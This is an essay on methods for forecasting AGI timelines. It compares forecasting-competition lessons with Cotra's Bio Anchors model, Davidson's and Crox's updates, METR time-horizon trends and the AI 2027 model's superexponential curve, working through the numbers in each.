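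Even so, the first attempt failed badly. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a hand-calculated six-hour forecast for a day in 1910. It predicted that air pressure at one place in Germany would rise by 145 millibars, which is physically absurd. The pressure had barely changed. The error came mainly from small imbalances in the starting data, which the equations amplified.

Later forecasters learned to correct such problems, partly because they could check every forecast within days. They now compare each forecast with new observations and use the differences to correct the starting data for the next one. Over longer periods, they also improve their approximations of clouds and other processes too small for the grid.

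Since 2023, machine-learning models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast have beaten leading physical weather models on many measures. GraphCast learned from about 40 years of global weather records and does not contain the equations of physics, though physical models had helped to reconstruct those records. With enough data and frequent checks, a forecaster may therefore need to know less about the mechanism.

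### Whether AGI timelines meet the conditions

Complex methods have won where forecasters had some combination of many related series, plenty of data, a fairly stable process, informative outside variables, known mechanisms, fast feedback and tests on unseen data. They won in M4 without outside variables, and they have won at forecasting supermarket demand even though nobody knows the equations that govern it. AGI timelines fall short on nearly all of these conditions.

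No AGI has ever arrived, so forecasters lack the most useful kind of related series, which would be records of past arrivals. AI benchmarks provide many series, but they mostly measure the same models from the same few companies, so they contain less information than the same number of independent series would. Records from other technologies are more independent. The 62 technologies that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues studied could help a forecaster estimate how steadily technological trends continue, but not how capable an AI must be to replace a workforce.

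AI timeline models also have little data to draw on. M5's teams had up to 59 million daily sales figures for individual products (30,490 series of up to 1,941 days each). METR's time-horizon series begins in 2019, and Nguyen and Fithian had data on 26 AI systems when they re-estimated it. An elaborate timeline model can use more data than a time-horizon trend because it also draws on hardware prices and research spending. The extra data helps, but not with the parts of the model it doesn't cover, such as how much compute AGI needs.

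AI progress is also not a stable process. Sales in the month after M5's training data followed much the same patterns as before, while AI progress depends on investment and on training methods that can change within a few years. Even over short periods, pretrained models adapted poorly to some changes. When the flow of the Potomac River dropped quickly, Wen and colleagues found that all the models they highlighted reacted too slowly. *Foundation or Formula?* tested three pretrained models on a simulated series that had levelled off. All three wrongly predicted a decline 25 to 48 steps ahead.

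A simple trend line also fails when the process changes. An elaborate model such as Davidson's can allow for a change that has barely begun, but past data can't confirm that the modeler has described it correctly.

AI forecasters have informative outside variables, including chip production and spending on training. In M5, outside variables reduced error by 13 percent for an ARIMA benchmark and by 6 percent for an exponential smoothing benchmark. But a shop knows when next month's holidays fall and sets its own prices, while an AI forecaster has to predict what AI companies will spend in 2035 before using that spending to predict anything else. Chip orders and data centers under construction give some idea of the next few years, which helps much more with a forecast for 2028 than with one for 2040.

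The mechanisms are only partly known. Researchers have measured how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as training compute grows, but they have no established equation for predicting the model's ability to do a job from those errors. Kokotajlo's comparison of Bio Anchors with climate models is weak on this point, because climate models use much of the same physics as weather models, while no physical law connects the number of synapses in a brain to the compute needed to train an AGI.

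AI timeline forecasts also get slow feedback. A forecaster who predicts AGI in 2040 may wait 14 years for a single result. By contrast, M5's teams made about 69,000 submissions while a public leaderboard scored them. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that accepts forecasts only before the outcomes exist, and that had already run more than 5,000 rounds on energy data. Predictions about next year's compute or time horizons get faster feedback, which can improve those parts of a model but doesn't test its threshold for AGI.

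Fair tests on unseen data are hard to arrange. M5's organizers hid the last 28 days of sales from everyone, which mattered because many teams misjudged their own work. 672 teams made at least one submission that would have beaten exponential smoothing, but only 415 chose such a submission as their final entry. Someone building an AI timeline model in 2026 already knows how fast AI progressed up to 2026, and may adjust the assumptions until the model reproduces it, perhaps without noticing. Hiding old data from the program doesn't solve this, because the modeler still remembers what happened. A fair test therefore needs forecasts published before the outcomes.

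### What carries over to dating AGI

The competitions that favored simple methods also differed from AGI forecasting, so their results don't establish that simple methods would forecast AGI better. Entrants predicted the next values of existing series, usually weeks or months ahead and at most six years ahead in M1. AGI is a single event, possibly many years away, and nobody knows what value of any series corresponds to it.

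Forecasting results do not transfer perfectly even between business datasets. In *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, Fildes compared how exponential smoothing performed on M4's daily series and on daily retail data. The method's average percentage error was 1.7 percent on M4 and 11.1 percent on the retail data. It improved on a seasonal no-change forecast by 15 percent on M4 and 27 percent on the retail data. Fildes concluded that organizations can use M4 to help decide which methods to try, but that each should then run a competition on its own data. An AGI forecaster can run such a competition for compute growth or benchmark scores, but not for the arrival of AGI.

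The uncertain threshold also limits how much a better extrapolation method can help. Suppose a forecaster's typical error from misjudging the trend is one year, and the threshold estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 64, or six doublings. These numbers are made up, but the threshold error is modest next to the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's anchors. If each doubling takes seven months, six doublings take 3.5 years. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the typical total error is √(3.5² + 1²), or 3.64 years. Eliminating the trend error would only reduce the total to 3.5 years.

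If a better method reduced the trend error by 10 percent, slightly more than Smyl's margin over the M4 benchmark, the total error would fall by about ten days, to 3.61 years. Even a perfect forecast of the trend would leave an error of 3.5 years. None of the M competitions tested how well anyone can estimate a threshold like this.

Some lessons from the competitions still apply because they don't depend on the kind of series. One is to compare every forecast with a simple benchmark, as Davidson did with his toy model. If the benchmark and the full model give different dates and nobody can explain why, that is a reason to distrust the full model, though the benchmark may be wrong too.

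Combining forecasts also remains sensible, because an average beats its typical member for dates as well as for sales. M5's winner still averaged six models despite having far more data than any AI forecaster. But AI timelines probably share many mistakes, which reduces the benefit of averaging them. Wen and colleagues noticed the same problem in pretrained models, which often made similar errors at the same time, so their agreement was not a sign that they were right.

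AI timeline models can also be tested on new data, but only the parts that produce early results. A modeler can publish yearly predictions for compute, spending and time horizons, and replace any part that repeatedly predicts worse than a no-change forecast or a plain trend. The M5 teams that chose the wrong submission did so despite having a leaderboard and five years of data. AI forecasters have less to guide them, so they have even more reason to record predictions in advance.

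The competitions do not show that a trend line will predict AGI's arrival better than an elaborate model. Green and Armstrong put the burden of proof on complex methods, which is reasonable for next year's benchmark scores, where forecasters can test a simple method on similar cases. To predict AGI, someone using a trend line must also choose a threshold. Neither simple methods nor elaborate models have a record of getting that right, even though elaborate models have succeeded with weather and retail sales.

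## How one wrong parameter moved the Bio Anchors forecast

Researchers have measured how fast spending grew and how fast hardware and algorithms improved since Bio Anchors was published, so we can now check those parts of the forecast, though not yet Cotra's date of about 2050 for AGI. Cotra was roughly right about spending and hardware but badly wrong about algorithms.

### What grew faster than expected

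In its 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten used a comparison by John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their forecasts for spending and for the price of compute were close, so Cotra had more or less foreseen the boom in data centers. Both made a smaller mistake by ignoring the possibility that training runs would get longer. Their large mistake was about algorithmic progress, because they expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3 times.

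A short formula shows how much this matters. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it gains log₁₀(g) orders of magnitude a year, so the time needed to close a gap of G orders of magnitude is:

years = G / log₁₀(g)

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, a gap of roughly 12 orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth, closing it takes 12 / 0.556, or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold growth it takes 12 / 1.029, or about 12 years. Correcting the inputs one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

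| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's inputs | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for more than eight of the ten years. Cotra would instead have had to cut the compute requirement about 50,000-fold to move the first date as far.

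The last row assumes that growth continues at the same pace until 2032. By then the largest training run would use about three million times as much computation as GPT-3, with algorithms about 360,000 times as efficient. Growth could well slow before then.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates, but that result also depends on a new compute threshold for AGI, which Crox estimated. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then applied Davidson's estimate of the distance from slight to full automation, which lowered the threshold from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². Davidson's best-guess inputs had given a date of about 2040. The new growth rates alone moved it to late 2034, the new threshold alone to 2032, and both together to late 2028. The 2030 figure is an average over cautious and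 aggressive scenarios. The measured growth rates therefore account for only about half of the correction, and the rest depends on Crox's judgment of how much research AI could already do.

### Where the low figure came from

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

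Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. They took six classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 model. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six, the computation required halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

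Cotra also had evidence that optimization software had improved at a similar rate, with solving times on fixed hardware halving about every 13 months over 21 years. An older study of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, but Cotra relied on a colleague's summary of it because the study mostly predated deep learning.

She then slowed the rate. Researchers could work directly on improving ImageNet results, but nobody could do the same for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra settled on a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, or a 1.2- to 1.4-fold improvement a year. She expected many readers to disagree with the adjustment, and some to prefer adjusting in the other direction.

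Cotra's adjustment to the ImageNet rate contributed less to the error than the rate itself. On a logarithmic scale, lowering the rate from 1.7-fold to 1.3-fold accounts for a little under a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If Cotra had used the ImageNet rate unchanged, the constant-growth date would have been about 2038, still six years later than with all the corrected inputs.

According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains. Building the most capable language models is hard, so more gains remained. Epoch AI attributes the threefold yearly fall in the cost of developing a model partly to better data. The AlexNet test can't detect that improvement because it always uses the same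 photographs.

The threefold figure is an estimate too. Companies rarely train old and new algorithms side by side at full scale, so researchers have to use past records to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of bigger training runs. The estimate will be too low if companies save their best algorithms for their biggest runs, because some of the gain from the algorithms will look like a gain from size, and too high if the best algorithms appear in smaller runs.

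### Why Cotra's median was later than 2042

Even with the low figure for algorithms, constant growth gives a date ten years earlier than the full model's median of 2052. One reason is that, according to Epoch AI, Cotra expected the size of training runs to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. At the simplified calculation's rate of 2.5-fold a year, an increase of 12 orders of magnitude takes 30 years, though the rapid growth before 2025 covers part of that increase.

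The full model also limits spending, hardware and algorithms, and assigns a 10 percent probability to AGI needing more compute than any anchor suggests. Both push the median later still.

The limit on algorithms also affects the correction. If Cotra had entered a threefold yearly improvement without changing the limit, her model would have reached the limit sooner and then gained nothing more from algorithms. This might explain a claim that looks odd in hindsight, that the model already included algorithmic progress and wasn't very sensitive to it. Yudkowsky had imagined Open Philanthropy giving this reply to his criticisms, as Astral Codex Ten described in 2022.

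### Putting in the superforecasters' numbers

The superforecasters' inputs, which moved the model's median to about 2090, differed from Cotra's in both directions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures with the median answers of about 30 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
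| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years (2 at first) | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, her worst input, but much further off on spending, one of her best. With their numbers, the chance that a developer could afford to train a transformative model by 2050 fell from 46 percent to 20 percent. Their most aggressive plausible inputs gave a median date of about 2065, and their most conservative gave one after 2100. Their spending forecast made the biggest difference, and it was already too low by 2023, when the largest known training run had cost more than they expected for 2024.

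Together, their inputs make effective compute roughly double each year. Almost two thirds of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithmic progress, which eventually stops in Cotra's model. Correcting the parameter that later proved most important didn't make the forecast accurate, because the other inputs got worse.

The comparison is a little unfair to the superforecasters because the tournament asked them about retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The tournament also asked about progress on ImageNet rather than progress toward AGI, so it was partly luck that their figure for algorithms was better.

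The superforecasters also didn't believe the result. When asked directly, they gave a median 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, while Cotra's model gave about 35 percent using their inputs. Their definition required the world economy to grow more than 15 percent in a year, which Cotra's model doesn't predict directly. But when the same survey asked about AGI, which is closer to the milestone in her model, they still gave only 13 percent. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters also put a 50 percent chance on "advanced AI" by 2060. Agreeing about prices and budgets evidently would not have settled their disagreement with Cotra.

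### Was the model at fault, or just the input?

Astral Codex Ten argues that the structure of Cotra's model was sound, but one bad input made its forecast date wrong. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and measures of progress rose fairly smoothly. Cotra's estimates would also have barely changed if she had kept only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days, because the stranger anchors, some very high and some very low, roughly cancel.

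Fast growth also makes the compute requirement matter less. At 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than three years, compared with more than five at 3.6-fold. At the faster rate, the anchors' dates span only about 13 years, from about 2025 for the lifetime anchor (10²⁸ FLOP) to about 2038 for the evolution anchor (10⁴¹ FLOP). The lifetime anchor's date has already passed without transformative AI.

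Part of this defense is weaker than it looks, because Cotra's horizon is a different quantity from METR's. Astral Codex Ten rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds because METR's tests show that AI can already do tasks that take people much longer. But an AI trained on very short horizons might still learn to do long tasks.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with people who had used biology to forecast when AI would arrive. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that evolution and engineers build things so differently that the resources one used are almost no guide to what the other will need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers will use 20 watts. He also expected researchers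 to find a new approach before they could afford the brute-force one, so he thought a forecast of 2050 was too late.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly didn't make about how developers would build transformative AI. 2050 could still be correct as a soft upper limit, but a limit 20 years too late would have been little help to anyone deciding what to do in the 2020s.

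Critics of the 2026 retrospective took Yudkowsky's side. One of their arguments was that multiplying guesses works only if none of them could be extremely wrong. If a forecaster multiplies five independent guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, some of the errors cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five, which is why rough estimates of everyday quantities often work. But an estimate of the compute needed for AGI could easily be wrong by a factor of a billion. Averaging a far-fetched high anchor with a far-fetched low one also doesn't show that the middle is right, since the forecaster chose the weights.

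The two sides also disagree about whether the new approach Yudkowsky predicted has arrived. From 2024, developers got large gains by letting models reason for longer before they answer. The critics count this as such an approach, but Astral Codex Ten considers the change too small. It still gives Yudkowsky credit for the direction of his forecast, because he had argued that AGI would come before 2050 if existing methods succeeded quickly or new ones replaced them. However, that argument gives no estimate of how long before 2050 AGI would come.

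The growth figures show that effective compute was a useful thing to forecast, which counts against Yudkowsky's more sweeping doubts. They can't settle the dispute, though, because his main objection was to the threshold, which nobody can check until AGI arrives. The claim that Cotra's date is 20 years too late also relies on newer forecasts. The expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 still had a median of 2050, although the AI Futures Project expected Superhuman AI Researchers in 2027.

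A third critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, thought the model's complexity added little. Astral Codex Ten recounts that nostalgebraist called it a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and remarked in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. That forecast, not Moore's law, turned out to be the problem. The formula for closing the gap supports the broader complaint, since it uses only two numbers, G and g, and its result is within about ten years of the full model's median. Most of the measurable error came from g, although much of Cotra's long report is about G.

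In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn criticized Cotra for entering single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices instead of distributions that change over time. This made the model overconfident. It gave only about an 8 percent chance of a transformative model being affordable by 2030, which many forecasters now consider a likely date for AGI. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if Cotra had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

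That would probably have helped, but less than it seems. The fastest of Cotra's sources had a halving time of 13 months, or a 1.9-fold improvement each year. Even that rate gives a constant-growth date of about 2037. A distribution covering all her evidence would still have left out the threefold figure unless she had deliberately made it wider.

Hobbhahn's version of the model had a median of about 2036. He assumed that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which is roughly the unadjusted ImageNet rate and also far too slow. Much of the shift came from two other changes. He assumed that AGI would need about a third as much computation per second as the brain, while Cotra had assumed ten times as much, and he cut the combined weight of the evolution and genome anchors from 20 percent to 4 percent. He also assumed slower hardware progress, an assumption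 he later withdrew. His date was closer to current forecasts than Cotra's, but that doesn't show that he had found the right correction.

### Would a trend line have done better in 2020?

Forecasters in 2020 had no time-horizon data, but they had a well-known trend in training compute. In 2018 OpenAI had reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Someone who extended that trend from GPT-3 across 12 orders of magnitude, ignoring algorithmic progress, would have predicted AGI in 2032, the same date the corrected calculation gives.

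The agreement is luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. Epoch AI later found that OpenAI's growth rate was too high, with signs that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms, which the line leaves out, happened to make up the missing factor of three. Later analysis put the historical doubling time at about six months, or fourfold growth a year, and a line with that slope gives a date of 2040. Either line would have come closer to current forecasts than Cotra's 2052, mainly because growth doesn't slow down in either one.

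But neither would have shown what had gone wrong. Crox could replace the algorithmic figure with a better one and see how far the date moved. A forecaster using the OpenAI trend line who learned in 2025 that training compute was growing much more slowly than tenfold a year would have pushed the date back, even though faster algorithmic progress was a reason to leave it almost unchanged.

Extrapolating the trend also requires a threshold, and the 12 orders of magnitude came from Bio Anchors. With tenfold annual growth, the lifetime anchor gives 2025 and the evolution anchor gives 2038, compared with 2028 and 2050 with fourfold growth. A forecast of AGI in 2030 would require a threshold of about 10³³ FLOP with tenfold growth and 10²⁹ with fourfold growth, a 10,000-fold difference due only to the estimate of the past trend.

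## How much choice a simple trend line hides

Besides a growth rate, a forecaster drawing a trend line has to choose which series to extend, which stretch of past data to fit, what shape of curve to use and what value counts as the milestone. Most of these choices aren't visible in the finished line. METR's time horizon is a good series for seeing how much they matter, because many recent forecasts extend it and METR publishes enough data for others to redo the calculation.

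### The measurements behind the line

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the organization re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table shows four of them, along with a later result that Cotra discusses:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
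| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. It later added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and its estimate for the same model rose by 55 percent. The same changes lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the trend line became steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

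Mistakes in the analysis can matter too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then corrected this to about 12 in March 2026. It also gives a figure of at least 16 hours, the most the tasks could measure at the time, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May.

The newest estimates are the least certain because there are few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timing for 29 percent of tasks across the whole set. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of its time, so solving one or two more of them would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Many of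 the 14 were cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which AI companies were already training their models to solve.

These problems affect the level of the line more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about eight months if it doubles every seven.

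ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, so the measured horizons of newer models are too low and the true trend is steeper than the measured one.

A forecaster also has to choose a success rate. GPT-5's original horizon was 25 minutes at 80% success, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. The gap is about 2.5 doublings, or 10 to 17 months of progress. METR (2026) warns in a research note that the two figures are not fully independent, because both come from a curve with only two parameters. If a model starts solving some very long tasks but gets no better at short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved.

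Forecasters can also extrapolate other series. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that this number is harder to interpret than a length of time. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolated how much AI speeds up AI research, which implied superintelligence within a year.

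### From twelve hours to a date

Suppose a forecaster starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes steady exponential growth. The calculation is:

number of doublings = log₂(threshold / 12 hours)

time to wait = number of doublings × doubling time

If a working year is 2,000 hours, a working month is about 167. A one-month task is then 3.8 doublings away, a one-year task 7.4, and a ten-year task 10.7. These are the dates for three doubling times, each of which is close to one that METR has reported for some period:

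| Threshold | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | January 2027 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | December 2027 | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | October 2028 | September 2029 | May 2032 |

All nine dates come from the same measurement and the same type of curve, yet they span more than five years. If the three-month column and the ten-year row are excluded, the remaining dates still run from May 2027 to mid-2030.

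The table also uses 12 hours as the exact horizon, but the confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With four-month doublings, the one-year date would be December 2028 at the bottom of that interval and October 2027 at the top, a difference of 14 months. Changing the threshold from a month to a year moves the date by about as much.

Data can narrow the starting value and the doubling time, but not the threshold. Cotra gives a reason why a fairly low threshold might be enough. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and teams nearly always split projects that take years into smaller pieces. If AI agents can divide work this way, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some managing the others.

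Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might also take two months. METR tries to exclude work that divides easily, so it counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But longer tasks that don't divide are harder to find. At some point the horizon may stop measuring a distinct ability, and the difference between the one-year and ten-year rows would then mean very little.

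### The choice of window and Cotra's 2026 forecast

Cotra's January 2026 median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year shows how much depends on where the fitted data begin. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied just under 20 hours. She went higher because growth might recently have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to her median. It at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably.

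Different windows would have given her very different forecasts. The next table starts from Opus 4.5's horizon, which was 4.8 hours on METR's old tasks and 5.3 on the new ones, and continues each of METR's fitted trends for 13 months, to the end of 2026:

| Data used | Doubling time, old tasks | Forecast | Doubling time, new tasks | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours | 196 days | 22 hours |
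| Since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours | 131 days | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours | 89 days | 124 hours |

METR published the results for the new tasks two weeks after Cotra made her forecast, but she could have calculated the old-task figures from horizons that were already public. Her median of 24 hours was close to the figures from the two longer windows. The shortest window would have given 62 hours, well above her 80th percentile. On the new tasks it gives 124 hours, which fits her March guess of more than 100 hours.

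Cotra had some reason not to rely on the recent data alone. In its original paper, METR had already reported a doubling time of about three and a half months for 2024 and early 2025. But it based that estimate on only a few models, and it warned that training models to act as agents might have produced a one-time gain. If so, growth would slow again once developers had made the easy improvements.

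Data from the next few months did little to settle the question. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He had earlier seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was far shorter. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate. His figures place most of the speed-up in 2025, while METR's paper had already found a much faster pace in 2024. Estimates over such short periods depend heavily on which models fall at the start and end.

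Even people who accepted the faster rate disagreed about whether it would last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to METR's new estimates, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but its author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The author argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their total compute, its share could no longer grow so quickly.

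The Opus 4.6 result was weaker evidence than it seemed. It came two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that time, seven-month doublings would have raised the horizon from 5.3 hours to about 6.8, and 89-day doublings to about 9.7. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes both values.

The faster trend was visible by March 2025, and although nobody could have been sure that it would continue, Cotra could have allowed for it. Averaging the old-task forecasts of 20 and 62 hours with equal weight on a logarithmic scale gives about 35 hours. That would still probably have been too low, but with a range wide enough to include both lines, a result above 60 hours would not have been very surprising. Todd made a similar mistake in March 2025, when his figures for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026 also turned out too slow. The result of such a forecast depends on which trend the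 forecaster continues.

The faster trend seems to have continued. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's account of METR's November update, which included much longer tasks. It gives a four-month doubling time for the earlier chart and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

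### The curve in the AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* came with a forecast of when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters used two methods. The more complex one, "benchmarks and gaps", predicted when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company. The other, "time-horizon extension", was meant to be relatively simple. It extended the trend in METR's 80% horizon to a threshold, added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough, and shortened the result to allow for AI speeding up research.

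Lifland set the threshold at ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Nikola Jurkovic, another of the forecasters, set it at a month and a half. Both started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They also gave similar weight to an exponential curve, in which the doubling time stays the same, and a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

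In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, including its code. Much of it concerned the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T₀, the next takes 0.9T₀ and the one after that 0.81T₀, so the total time for n doublings is:

time = T₀ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches T₀ / 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. The horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, and when titotal put 2030 into the equation, the answer was a complex number.

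A curve like this can still be a useful approximation up to the threshold, but it makes the threshold and the starting value matter surprisingly little. These are the waiting times before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
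| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold gives a date more than two years later than Jurkovic's with the exponential curve, and eight months later with the superexponential curve. The last row comes from a Reddit user who put a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds into the published simulation. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds can't do anything, so on this curve the forecast comes almost entirely from the assumption that each doubling gets 10 percent shorter. The forecasters had entered both that 10 percent and the 15-minute starting horizon as fixed numbers, with no uncertainty.

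They expected faster-than-exponential growth for several reasons. One was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. Another was that long tasks share many skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from one month to two should require fewer new abilities than going from one day to two. Under the 10 percent rule, the later doubling takes about 63 percent as long as the earlier one. Titotal replied that AI systems learn from examples, and that there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks.

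The argument from infinite horizons is sound as far as it goes. If AI will eventually outperform people at every length of task, exponential growth can't continue all the way to that point. But the argument doesn't establish when growth will depart from an exponential, or that the right figure is 10 percent instead of 2. The historical data didn't favor such a curve either. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential was much the best. (A hyperbolic curve also reaches infinity at a finite date.)

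Another of their arguments supported the opposite conclusion. They had noted that companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them, and took this as a reason to expect faster growth. Suppose a company releases one model seven months after finishing it. Two years later, it releases a better one just a month after finishing it. The releases are 24 months apart, but the company finished the models 30 months apart, so a chart of release dates makes progress look faster than it was inside the company. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

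Titotal also drew several curves through METR's points that fit the past well but gave very different forecasts. Lifland and his colleagues liked this part of the critique and agreed that many curves fit the data, but they rejected most of the rest. They thought they should have given superexponential growth more weight than their original 45 percent.

The forecasters did accept that the model had errors, and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The most important error was a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. Fixing it moved Lifland's median about nine months later. Together, the corrections and improvements moved his median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The bug had also made the model fit past progress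 badly. After the fix, the superexponential version matched earlier time horizons much better, while the exponential version did worse. The forecasters admitted that the better match was luck, since they hadn't run the model on past data before publishing it.

Measurements from 2025 also counted against the early part of the original curve, though they don't rule out a later acceleration. When tdo posted GPT-5's results in August 2025, another reader pointed out that the superexponential line on the *AI 2027* chart reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The best model at the end of the year, Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of only about five hours, so its 80% horizon was almost certainly below four hours.

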